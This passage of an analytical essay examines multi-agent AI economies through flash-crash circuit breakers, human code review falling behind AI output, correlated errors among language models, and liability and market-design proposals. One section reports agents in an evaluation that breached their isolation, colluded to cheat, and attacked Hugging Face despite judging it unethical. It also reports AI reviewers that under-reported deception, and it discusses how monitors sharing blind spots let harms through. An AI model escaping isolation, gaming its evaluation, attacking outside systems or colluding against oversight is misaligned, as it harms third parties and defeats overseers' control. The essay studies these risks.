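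By 2:45:28 standing buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. Stop Logic acts when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would push the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six points either way.

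During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction to set the starting price, similar to the batch clearing that Chen and colleagues later simulated. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to return. CME Group (2010) credited it with the recovery, and although the exchange had an interest in saying so, an outside committee also judged that the pause had worked. But this was one event, and Stop Logic acts only after an unusually steep fall. Prices sometimes recover from such falls anyway, so nobody can be sure what would have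 happened without the pause.

Optimists can point out that an automatic rule ended the fall without waiting for a human decision, and that the market recovered within about 23 minutes. Pessimists can reply that a fund using an ordinary program for ordinary reasons helped to set off a crash that nobody wanted. The crash is better evidence for well-designed markets than for markets that regulate themselves, because traders pursuing their own profit did not stop it in time, and the exchange stopped it with a rule that it had written beforehand and that no trader could switch off.

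### What the exchange could do

Three features of the E-mini market made the pause possible. All trading in the contract took place on one exchange, so a pause there stopped all of it. The contract was standard and had a public price, so the exchange could define an abnormal price movement in advance. And everyone who used the exchange had to accept its authority to suspend trading.

Individual shares, which traded in many places, did much worse. Some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny because dealers had posted bids that low, never expecting anyone to accept them.

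Regulators responded by having exchanges extend halts to individual shares. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) describes a trial rule under which a price change of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in that share on every market for at least five minutes. A halt in the E-mini already stopped all trading in it because it traded in only one place, and the rule did the same for shares that traded on several markets. But in several cases a single mistaken trade set off an unnecessary pause, and trading stayed closed for the full five minutes even if buyers had already come back.

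The committee also struggled with how long a halt should last. Five seconds had been enough in May 2010, but it might not be enough if prices fell because of bad news. During the crash, many firms' programs shut down until senior staff could review what had happened and restart them by hand. In a longer emergency, a series of five-second pauses might give only programs time to respond. The committee therefore suggested a second, longer halt if the short one did not bring buyers back. But it thought the existing market-wide halts, which could last an hour or more, were too long and might add to the uncertainty, so it proposed cutting the first of them to as little as ten minutes.

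So a halt has to be short enough for a fast market but long enough for people to understand what went wrong, and doing both may become harder as agents get faster. Exchanges have continued to improve their safeguards. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a later safeguard that reacts to the speed of a price movement and can pause a whole group of related products at once. But sudden crashes did not end in 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues mention another episode in American government bonds in October 2014 and suggest that such events may be a lasting feature of automated markets.

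An economy of AI agents might have none of the E-mini's advantages. Agents could hire contractors, rent computers and order parts on thousands of sites, often through private contracts whose normal price outsiders don't know. No operator would see all of this activity or be able to stop it. Payment companies might come closest, since they can see and refuse transactions from many sites, but they wouldn't see the decisions behind them.

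Stopping can also do harm. Futures traders lose little by waiting five seconds, but an electricity grid must match supply and demand continuously. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical grid run by many AI agents, in which a mistake causes a widespread blackout. The scenario isn't evidence that such a blackout is likely, but it illustrates why some systems would need a safe way to keep running under simpler rules while people fix the agents.

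### More code than people can review

Software development better shows what happens to human checking when AI increases output over months instead of seconds. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. They reached the target only in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

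The company proposed 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes the company used to propose, it now proposed 310, and the number without any human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
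|---|---|---|
| **All proposed changes** | 100 | 310 |
| **Reviewed by a person** | 89 | 211 |
| **Reviewed with a written human comment** | 39 | 65 |
| **Not reviewed by any person** | 11 | 99 |
| **Reviewed by AI** | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing, yet the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Critch's boards give up their check-ins to decide faster, but at this company human review fell behind mainly because it could not grow as fast as the work. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

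This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

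These results are reassuring about frequent, visible mistakes but provide little evidence about rare and serious ones. Developers reverse a change only after someone finds a problem with it, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so its gain in output was probably larger than most firms would get.

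Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people are reviewing a smaller share of code changes, though the causes are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among the heaviest users of automation, the share reviewed by people fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects active throughout. But this group was reviewing only about 50% before AI coding agents were in use, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

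*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that open-source developers closed most of the changes people wrote with AI without any explicit review. Studies disagree somewhat about whether review slows AI-written changes. He and colleagues found that these changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from coding agents in general merged faster on average than human ones, even though four of the five agents received more comments. The results may differ because agents get easier tasks in some projects than in others.

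### Monitors that run at machine speed

Optimists can reply that monitoring and defence can run at machine speed too, so people don't have to keep up unaided. Stop Logic did so in 2010, and AI reviewers did much of the checking at the company He and colleagues studied. Some evidence also suggests that AI reviewers do not automatically approve work by other software. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) looks at Copilot, an AI reviewer on the code-hosting site GitHub. At any given moment, bot-written changes that Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to merge, while human-written ones were about 4% more likely. But slow merging may reflect poor changes or a long queue, and it does not measure how many defects the reviewer caught.

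The reply succeeds only if the monitors are reliable and fail in different cases from the agents they watch. Suppose agents make 100,000 trades an hour and one in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful trades lets through five of the 100 harmful trades each hour. Adding a second, equally reliable monitor whose misses are unrelated to the first one's reduces this to an average of one every four hours.

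Now suppose 50 of the 100 harmful trades come from a flaw that the monitors share, perhaps because they run on the same model as the agents. All 50 get through, however many such monitors the market adds. Even a very fast monitor that catches 95% of ordinary errors can miss the errors it shares with the agents, which are the ones most likely to spread.

Prices, which Hayek relied on to reveal mistakes, have a similar weakness. Hadfield and Koh explain that errors by agents shopping on people's behalf need not distort prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if the agents all favour the same marketplace, or if someone manipulates them, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

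False alarms create a different problem. If the monitor also flags 1% of the harmless trades, it raises 999 false alarms an hour along with 95 true ones. A person would have to examine a case about every three seconds, and more than nine in ten would be harmless. Letting the monitor halt trading by itself would remove the need for a reviewer, but the market would stop about every three seconds. If the agents traded ten times as much, the false alarm rate would have to fall to a tenth to keep the number of false alarms from rising.

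Stop Logic avoided most of these difficulties because it was simple. It compared a price with a fixed range, without judging whether a trade was wise or sharing a model or strategy with the traders. Such a rule is hard to fool in the ways an AI reviewer might be fooled, but it works only where trouble shows up quickly in a number that someone is already measuring. A dangerous change to a program may not show up in any such number until after it has done damage.

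Some harms also emerge too slowly to trigger an alarm. A monitor designed to detect sudden jumps would probably have missed the delayed rise in margins at German petrol stations, however fast it ran.

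## Whether many agents amount to many independent judgments

A monitor that shares the flaws of the agents it watches will miss some of their worst errors, and a market whose agents share flaws can fail in the same way. Agents must err and act independently for prices to average out their mistakes and for rivals to catch one another's errors, as optimists expect. A thousand agents that run on three or four models may supply only a few independent judgments.

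### When mistakes leave prices informative

An agent that misjudges what its principal wants can buy her the wrong goods. Hadfield and Koh distinguish this from a wider harm, in which many such purchases distort prices so they no longer reflect what people want. Those prices then mislead everyone who relies on them, including people who shop for themselves. Hadfield and Koh's two conditions together rule out the wider harm: each buyer has little effect on the price, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero.

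Suppose 1,000 agents are buying coffee, and each overvalues or undervalues a bag by $1 at random. Their average error is typically about 3 cents, so the price hardly moves, even though some people end up with coffee they didn't much want. Now suppose every agent overvalues a bag by $1 because they all learned from the same enthusiastic reviews. The average error is $1 however many agents there are. The price rises, and growers plant more coffee than people want.

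Copies can break both conditions at once. A buyer with 40% of the market can move the price alone, and 400 of 1,000 small buyers can move it just as far if they all make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes do not always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which agents' distorted choices lower prices, and this can benefit consumers more than the mistakes harm them. This might happen if, for example, agents switched sellers over smaller price differences than their principals would. But producers who relied on prices would still be slightly wrong about what people want.

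### What a thousand similar judges are worth

Let each of *N* agents estimate something with an error of variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of their average combines *N* variances of *s*² with *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r·s*², all divided by *N*²:

variance of the average = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*]

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and a thousand agents reduce the variance a thousandfold. If *r* is 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.3007*s*², about what 3.3 independent judges would achieve. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 2.7 independent judges, and a million to only 3.3, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/*r*.

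The reason is easier to see in the form that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses. It divides each model's underlying error into two parts:

error = √*r* × (shared part) + √(1 − *r*) × (own part)

Averaging cancels the part of the error specific to each model but not the part they share. The formula also omits any constant bias, such as a fixed preference for one marketplace, which averaging cannot reduce either.

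### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they had different developers and designs.

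These agreement rates are not the *r* of the formula, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models failed. A third test comes closer to measuring *r*. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared their ratings with a person's. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, since any oddity in the human rating counts as an error that all the models share.

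The figure is even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows more directly why copies add so little. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. A model's repeated answers to the same question varied almost independently around its usual answer, so averaging them removed the variation. But the usual answer was often wrong, and other models were wrong in the same direction. Averaging across all 15 models did not noticeably reduce this error, though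 it would have cut independent errors almost fourfold.

Two other studies recorded only whether each answer was right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that interpret images as well as text, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 recent language models from nine makers. The last column of the table shows the limit 1/*r*, the maximum number of independent judges that such models could be equivalent to, however many are used.

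| Study | Task | Correlation between models' errors | Limit on independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | rating résumés | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | rough estimates, with extreme values limited | 0.60–0.69 | 1.4–1.7 |
| *Hidden Clones* | questions about images, models from different families | 0.53 | 1.9 |
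| Chen | mixed and harder test questions | 0.38–0.46 | 2.2–2.6 |

The limits are approximate, particularly in the last two rows, because the formula describes averages of estimates rather than votes on right answers. Some questions are also hard for everybody, and others are faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test. But faulty questions do not seem to explain most of the correlation. When *Shared Item-Level Error* removed suspected errors in its answer key, the models' average error per question changed by only about 5%. On tasks like these, a crowd of different models seems to be worth one to three independent judges.

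### When every reviewer misses the same case

Pairwise correlation can understate the danger when safety depends on at least one agent catching a mistake. Suppose three reviewers each miss two of four fraudulent trades. Anna misses trades 1 and 2, Ben misses 1 and 3, and Carla misses 1 and 4. Any two of them share exactly one miss, as independence would predict, so each pair's correlation is zero. Yet all three miss trade 1. If Carla missed trades 2 and 3 instead, every pairwise correlation would still be zero, but at least one reviewer would catch each fraudulent trade.

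Chen looked for such shared failures among 67 models from 21 makers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few to measure the gap precisely, but it suggests that one more model is less likely to catch what the others missed than the pairwise correlations imply.

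Voting does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even when errors are independent, so correlation may not explain the whole difference. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often did not select it.

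Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model marked another's work. The marker accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own maker. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that a supervisor cannot easily distinguish this from success, because the agents checking the work would also agree if they all had the same blind spot.

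### Employers that share an algorithm

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that could each replace their own recruiters with a shared algorithm. They showed that firms can hire worse people overall when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's recruiters. They called this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop.

For example, suppose two firms hire one person each, in random order, from three applicants, only one of whom is good. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% and last 10%. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first only 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%, but the two recruiters err independently. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them hires her 90% of the time. If both use recruiters, one of them hires her about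 93% of the time, because when the first firm passes her over, the second firm's recruiter ranks her independently and may still choose her.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The table gives firm A's chance of hiring the good applicant.

| | B uses its recruiter | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its recruiter** | 47% | 43% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 53% | 45% |

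Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and end up with a 45% chance each, when they could have had 47%. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm acts reasonably. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, so monoculture is not always a mistake.

Kim and colleagues found some of this trade-off when they simulated hiring with real résumés and language models. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model. But accuracy seems to have mattered more than diversity, since firms did best when they all drew on a small set of recent models from five companies, even though those models made more similar errors than models picked at random.

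The results for applicants were mixed. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job. In another version of the simulation, each firm could hire only one person and kept making offers until somebody accepted. Sharing a model then gave successful applicants jobs they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying everywhere. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times when firms chose at random.

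### What happened at Hugging Face

The studies above measure shared errors on tests. In July 2026 an accident let researchers see how copies behaved when one proposed something the others should have refused. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

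Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the agents compromised some of Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The agents did little to check one another. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. At least one agent refused, and the *Brief independent investigation* quotes it calling the activity malicious. The attack wound down only after many of the agents stopped running and Hugging Face shut out the rest. Those that stopped probably did so because something outside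 the group ended their runs.

A refusal helps most when the plan needs everyone's cooperation or when the agent that refuses can alert someone with the power to intervene. Any one of Drexler's rival critics could stop a deceptive plan by exposing it, but the other agents at Hugging Face could carry on without one that refused.

We can't infer from the 90% figure how often copies in general would join such an attack, because the agents in contact were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and most had already been looking for ways to cheat. They also read each other's messages, so some may have joined because others persuaded them rather than because they had the same training. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could also have contributed.

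The incident provides even less evidence about agents from rival makers. About 95% of those involved were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They all worked for the same company on similar tasks, and none had a customer who would lose if another agent cheated. The incident doesn't show whether a competitor's agent would have been more likely to expose the plan, because exposure would benefit its principal, or to join in.

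Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records in their investigation because the records were so long. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the reviewing agent did not clearly report the deception. Another reviewing agent checked that report and suggested that it might have overstated the concern. The investigators saw no specific sign that the reviewers were lying, but they could not rule it out.

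The agents were also running under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. If so, a separate control would have caught what the agents did not stop among themselves, although this is OpenAI's assessment of its own products.

### What might make agents differ

The tests of shared error gave every model the same question and facts. Agents in a market, like Hayek's "man on the spot", would often know different things. One agent might know about an idle machine in Leeds and another about a late shipment in Rotterdam, and a price can combine the two facts even if both agents run on the same model. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect prices to work better than the test results suggest.

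However, differences in information must far outweigh the effects of a shared model for many agents to be worth many independent judges. Suppose half the variance in each agent's errors comes from gaps in its local knowledge, which are independent across agents, and half comes from its model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 between agents. The overall correlation is then 0.3, and a thousand agents are again worth about 3.3 independent judges. For them to be worth 100, the correlation would have to be about 0.009.

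Drexler's separately built services were meant to differ in their tasks and training, and developers can still specialise agents that share a model. There is little evidence that this makes their errors less alike. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that changing a model's instructions or the randomness of its answers did not restore the variety missing from its output. Variety was lower still in models that developers had fine-tuned on human feedback. That training makes a model generally more agreeable to users, however. Training one copy on shipping records and another on medical bills might have a different effect, but researchers do not yet seem to have measured this.

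Agents with different principals have different goals, but not necessarily different beliefs. In the sale of a used van, the buyer's agent seeks a low price and the seller's agent a high one, so the buyer's agent has good reason to look for defects. But if both agents run on a model that cannot recognise a certain kind of rust, neither will find it. Opposed interests are probably a better safeguard against deliberate deception than against ignorance that both agents share.

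Using models from different makers has better support. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three versions of a program, all written by agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the instructions they received. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of equal quality.

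Whether two models share a maker is a poor guide to how independent their judgments are. In Chen's tests, correlations were only 0.02 to 0.07 higher between models from the same maker than between models from different makers. *Hidden Clones* found a larger gap, 0.67 for the same maker and 0.53 for different makers, while *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference. Different makers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

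Suppose the judgments of copies of one model have a correlation of 0.9, and those of different models have a correlation of 0.4. A very large population that runs on one model is then equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Dividing the population equally among five models raises this number to 2, and dividing it among 50 raises it only to about 2.4. So a few rival models make a market's judgments considerably more independent, but much more independence would require other kinds of checks, such as human inspectors or simple fixed rules.

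Correlated agents can still be better than more independent ones if they make smaller mistakes. A thousand AI forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would beat a thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 if each person's error variance were more than about 3.8 times that of each AI. The AI forecasters may be a much better choice on ordinary days, but they are a worse one if their rare errors are severe, because nearly all of them will make those errors together.

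Similarity can also help agents cooperate. In the simplest version of Tennenholtz's result on programs that read each other's code, a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so neither owner gains by substituting a different program. Sharing a convention helped in the ambulance simulations, where copies without conflicting training almost always cleared a path. At Hugging Face, agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to understand without more context. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models.

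Whether people benefit depends on what the agents cooperate to do. If copies of the same agent easily agree on who should give way to an ambulance, they may just as easily keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

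## Whether AI agents can be held to rules and bargains

Agents that cooperate easily with their copies may still cheat everyone else. People deal with cheats partly through courts, contracts and company registers. This suggests a third position besides the optimists' and the pessimists', which is that AI agents will match the order of human markets only if somebody builds such institutions for them.

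Hadfield and Koh make the case by listing the laws that ordinary trade relies on. When a woman sells a bicycle, property law establishes that it was hers to sell. If the buyer pays now and she doesn't deliver the bicycle on Friday as promised, contract law gives him a remedy. If her brother closes the sale for her, the law of agency determines whether his promises bind her. Companies can own things and make contracts only because corporate law lets them.

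Enforcing rules and bargains depends on knowing who people are. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to tax and conscript its subjects. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no comparable register. If an agent offers a good price on a thousand tyres, the buyer may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a wholesaler, a fraudster or somebody no court could find.

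Some of these institutions could be private. Medieval merchants formed guilds and kept records of who had cheated, and Hadfield and Koh credit such private arrangements with much of the growth of trade before modern regulators existed. Agents might do the same, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts. But the agents in Imas and Krishnan's barter experiment never created money, although they recognised that it would help. An agent that cheats can also return under a new identity more easily than a medieval merchant could.

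In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh, Bryan (2025) expects that the missing institutions will mainly slow the use of agents. He thinks the hardest part of using an agent will be getting suppliers, customers and regulators to let it act. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen electric light in his kitchen. The tractor mattered more, but it took decades to spread because it needed new ploughs, mechanics, grain silos and larger farms.

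If Bryan is right, weak institutions may lead to fewer agents rather than a disorderly market of them. That seems likely where the people at risk can refuse to deal. A tyre dealer who doubts that an agent will pay can turn it away. People who breathe the fumes from someone else's delivery cannot refuse it, so weak institutions would do less to limit trades that harm outsiders.

### Who answers for an agent

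Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make agents accountable. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company who is legally responsible for everything it does. Anyone the agent harmed would then always have somebody to sue.

But few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even strict product liability, under which a maker pays without having been careless, has exceptions for customers' unforeseeable behaviour. Similarly, agency law binds a principal only to acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have, so a clerk whose job is to buy paper cannot commit his employer to buying a yacht. An AI agent told to "go make $1 million", however, has authority to do almost anything profitable, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will have reliable ways to restrict it.

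Bryan raises a related problem about signatures. Agents could easily negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person can understand, but that ease is worth less if somebody still has to read the contract. If a manager must sign it, she either accepts obligations she cannot know about or escapes them by pleading ignorance, in which case the other side cannot rely on the contract.

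The other way is to treat agents somewhat like corporations. An agent could sue and be sued in its own name, and it would hold assets that a court could seize to pay damages. A victim would not have to show that a human had foreseen what the agent did. But the victim could recover only what the agent owned, which would weaken the incentive to make the agent safe.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, an average of $100 a year. The table shows how much each possible defendant would save by eliminating the risk.

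| Who pays for the damage | Most that a court can collect | Yearly saving from eliminating the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **A large company** | $1 million | $100 |
| **An individual owner** | $50,000 | $5 |
| **The agent itself** | $1,000 | 10 cents |

An individual owner has the same problem as an incorporated agent, but it is less severe. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as for drivers. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 million would charge at least $100 a year on average, and could charge less for safer agents if it could identify them. Without compulsory insurance, a firm could give a risky agent almost no money and regularly withdraw the agent's profits, as some owners do with shell companies.

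Both approaches become harder to apply when many agents cause a loss together. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists possible sources of fault, including the underlying model, the software around it, the user's instructions, an attack by another agent, and misalignment that appears only when agents interact. It proposes treating a coordinated group of agents as a single entity for liability, much as the law treats a company. But unlike a company, a group of agents that has just begun working together may have no address or bank account, so the law would still need a rule for dividing the damages among the agents' owners.

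### Records and fresh starts

Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most small disputes, so traders also rely on reputation. If future partners can see from a record that an agent broke a contract, they can refuse to deal with it or demand better terms. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work showing that such records can sustain cooperation even among traders who rarely meet twice.

More records are not always better, though. A permanent blacklist may punish an accident too harshly. Customers may keep choosing the few agents with long, favourable histories and never discover that a newcomer is better. Agents may also be able to erase or falsify their records. In a model by Pei (2025) where players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down when they stay in the market for a long time, but can sometimes survive when they stay for a moderate time.

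An agent could also abandon its record and start again under a new identity. Suppose it can gain $1,000 by cheating, and its existing reputation would earn it $300 more than a new identity would. If a new identity is free, cheating and starting again leaves the agent $700 better off. An entry fee of more than $700 would make this unprofitable, but every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

Because an AI agent can be copied, it is unclear whether a bad record should attach to the running copy, its owner, or the underlying model. If it attaches to the copy, the owner can delete that copy and start another with a clean record. If it attaches to the owner, someone who had little control over what happened may be punished. If it attaches to the model, one bad deal could harm thousands of other users, although that might be reasonable when the copies share the flaw that caused it. A workable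 system probably needs all three kinds of record.

### A market that somebody designs

*Virtual Agent Economies* distinguishes planned agent economies from spontaneous ones, and closed ones from open ones. The table combines these two distinctions. Some of the examples come from the paper's researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto.

| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
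|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | a closed market for testing agents | a supervised trial in which agents allocate a farming district's water |
| **Spontaneous** | agents that trade mainly with each other because dealing with people is awkward | agents that simply join existing markets |

The researchers expect the bottom right-hand outcome unless something changes. They would rather control what passes in and out of the agent economy than seal it off completely, because an agent economy that could not affect anything outside it would be useless. For example, agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision, so that a crash among agents would not immediately spread to household savings.

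No single firm can decide how open the agent economy will be. A firm that connects its agents directly to customers and banks does business faster, while everybody shares the extra risk of a crash. So each firm may connect its agents even if all the firms would prefer a more cautious arrangement. The researchers call this a collective action problem and think it makes the spontaneous, open economy more likely.

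Some of the same researchers, joined by Krier, propose more detailed rules in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). They worry about what they call a patchwork AGI, a network of agents that can together do everything a person can, although no member can do so alone. For instance, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinating agent writes the report. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so they want to govern the interactions between agents as well.

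They propose four layers of protection: rules built into the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Under the market rules, every agent, including those created by other agents, would carry an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. A log that nobody can secretly alter would record agents' decisions. Agents would register for particular roles, such as data analyst, and receive only the access those roles require. Trading would halt automatically when activity became abnormal, much as it did under Stop Logic in 2010.

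Payments would depend on smart contracts, programs that release money when stated conditions hold. A smart contract can check that a file has arrived but not that the analysis in it is any good, so an AI judge would assess the analysis. The judge might share the blind spots of the agent that did the work, like the models that accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Tomašev and colleagues want the judges to come from independent bodies and to be strictly tested.

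An agent would also deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task and would lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. To see how large the bond must be, let *g* be the gain from cheating, *d* the chance that a cheat loses the bond, and *f* the chance that an honest agent loses it by mistake. Cheating doesn't pay if

bond > *g*/(*d* − *f*).

If cheating brings in $1,000, the overseer catches 20% of cheats, and it wrongly condemns 1% of honest agents, the bond must exceed about $5,260 to deter cheating. An honest agent then loses about $53 per task on average, so it will refuse any task that would earn it less. If the overseer catches 80% of cheats and still condemns 1% of honest agents, a bond of about $1,270 is enough, and the average loss falls to $13. Better detection makes the bond more effective against cheats and cheaper for honest agents. These figures apply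 only if whoever controls the agent cares about losing the money.

The minimum standards for agents include resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop them. The system would also have to track any agents to which a stopped agent had already passed parts of its task. Monitors would watch for signs such as collusion or a sudden rise in what a group of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some alarm thresholds secret, because agents that knew them could keep their activity just below the limit. But honest traders could then trigger a halt without knowing why. Stop Logic, by contrast, used a range fixed in advance.

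*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests dividing oversight into tiers. AI overseers would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators could place temporary holds on accounts, and people would review the hardest cases. This is a sensible use of scarce human attention, although people would see only what the automated tiers passed on.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single measure would be enough, and rely on layers of measures that fail in different circumstances. The layers may fail together if the traders, judges and overseers all run on similar models. Bonds and fixed spending limits would be less vulnerable to this, provided a simple test can trigger them. Many of the proposed measures are still undeveloped, so there is little evidence about how well the layers would work together.

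### Who would enforce the rules, and why firms would join

Someone would have to run the register, hold the bonds and order the halts. Krier's essay made the state the final guarantor, and Tomašev and colleagues also accept that their plan needs some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture the enforcement system and disable it or turn it against others. They want governors who are accountable and incorruptible, but stating that requirement does little to solve the problem of capture.

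A government could share the work with licensed private regulators, as Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed and Critch has endorsed. Auditors and insurers would compete to supervise firms, while the government set the goals and licensed the supervisors. Competition might produce better methods than a single agency would. It could also reward leniency, because a firm that pays for its own supervision may choose the least demanding supervisor, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

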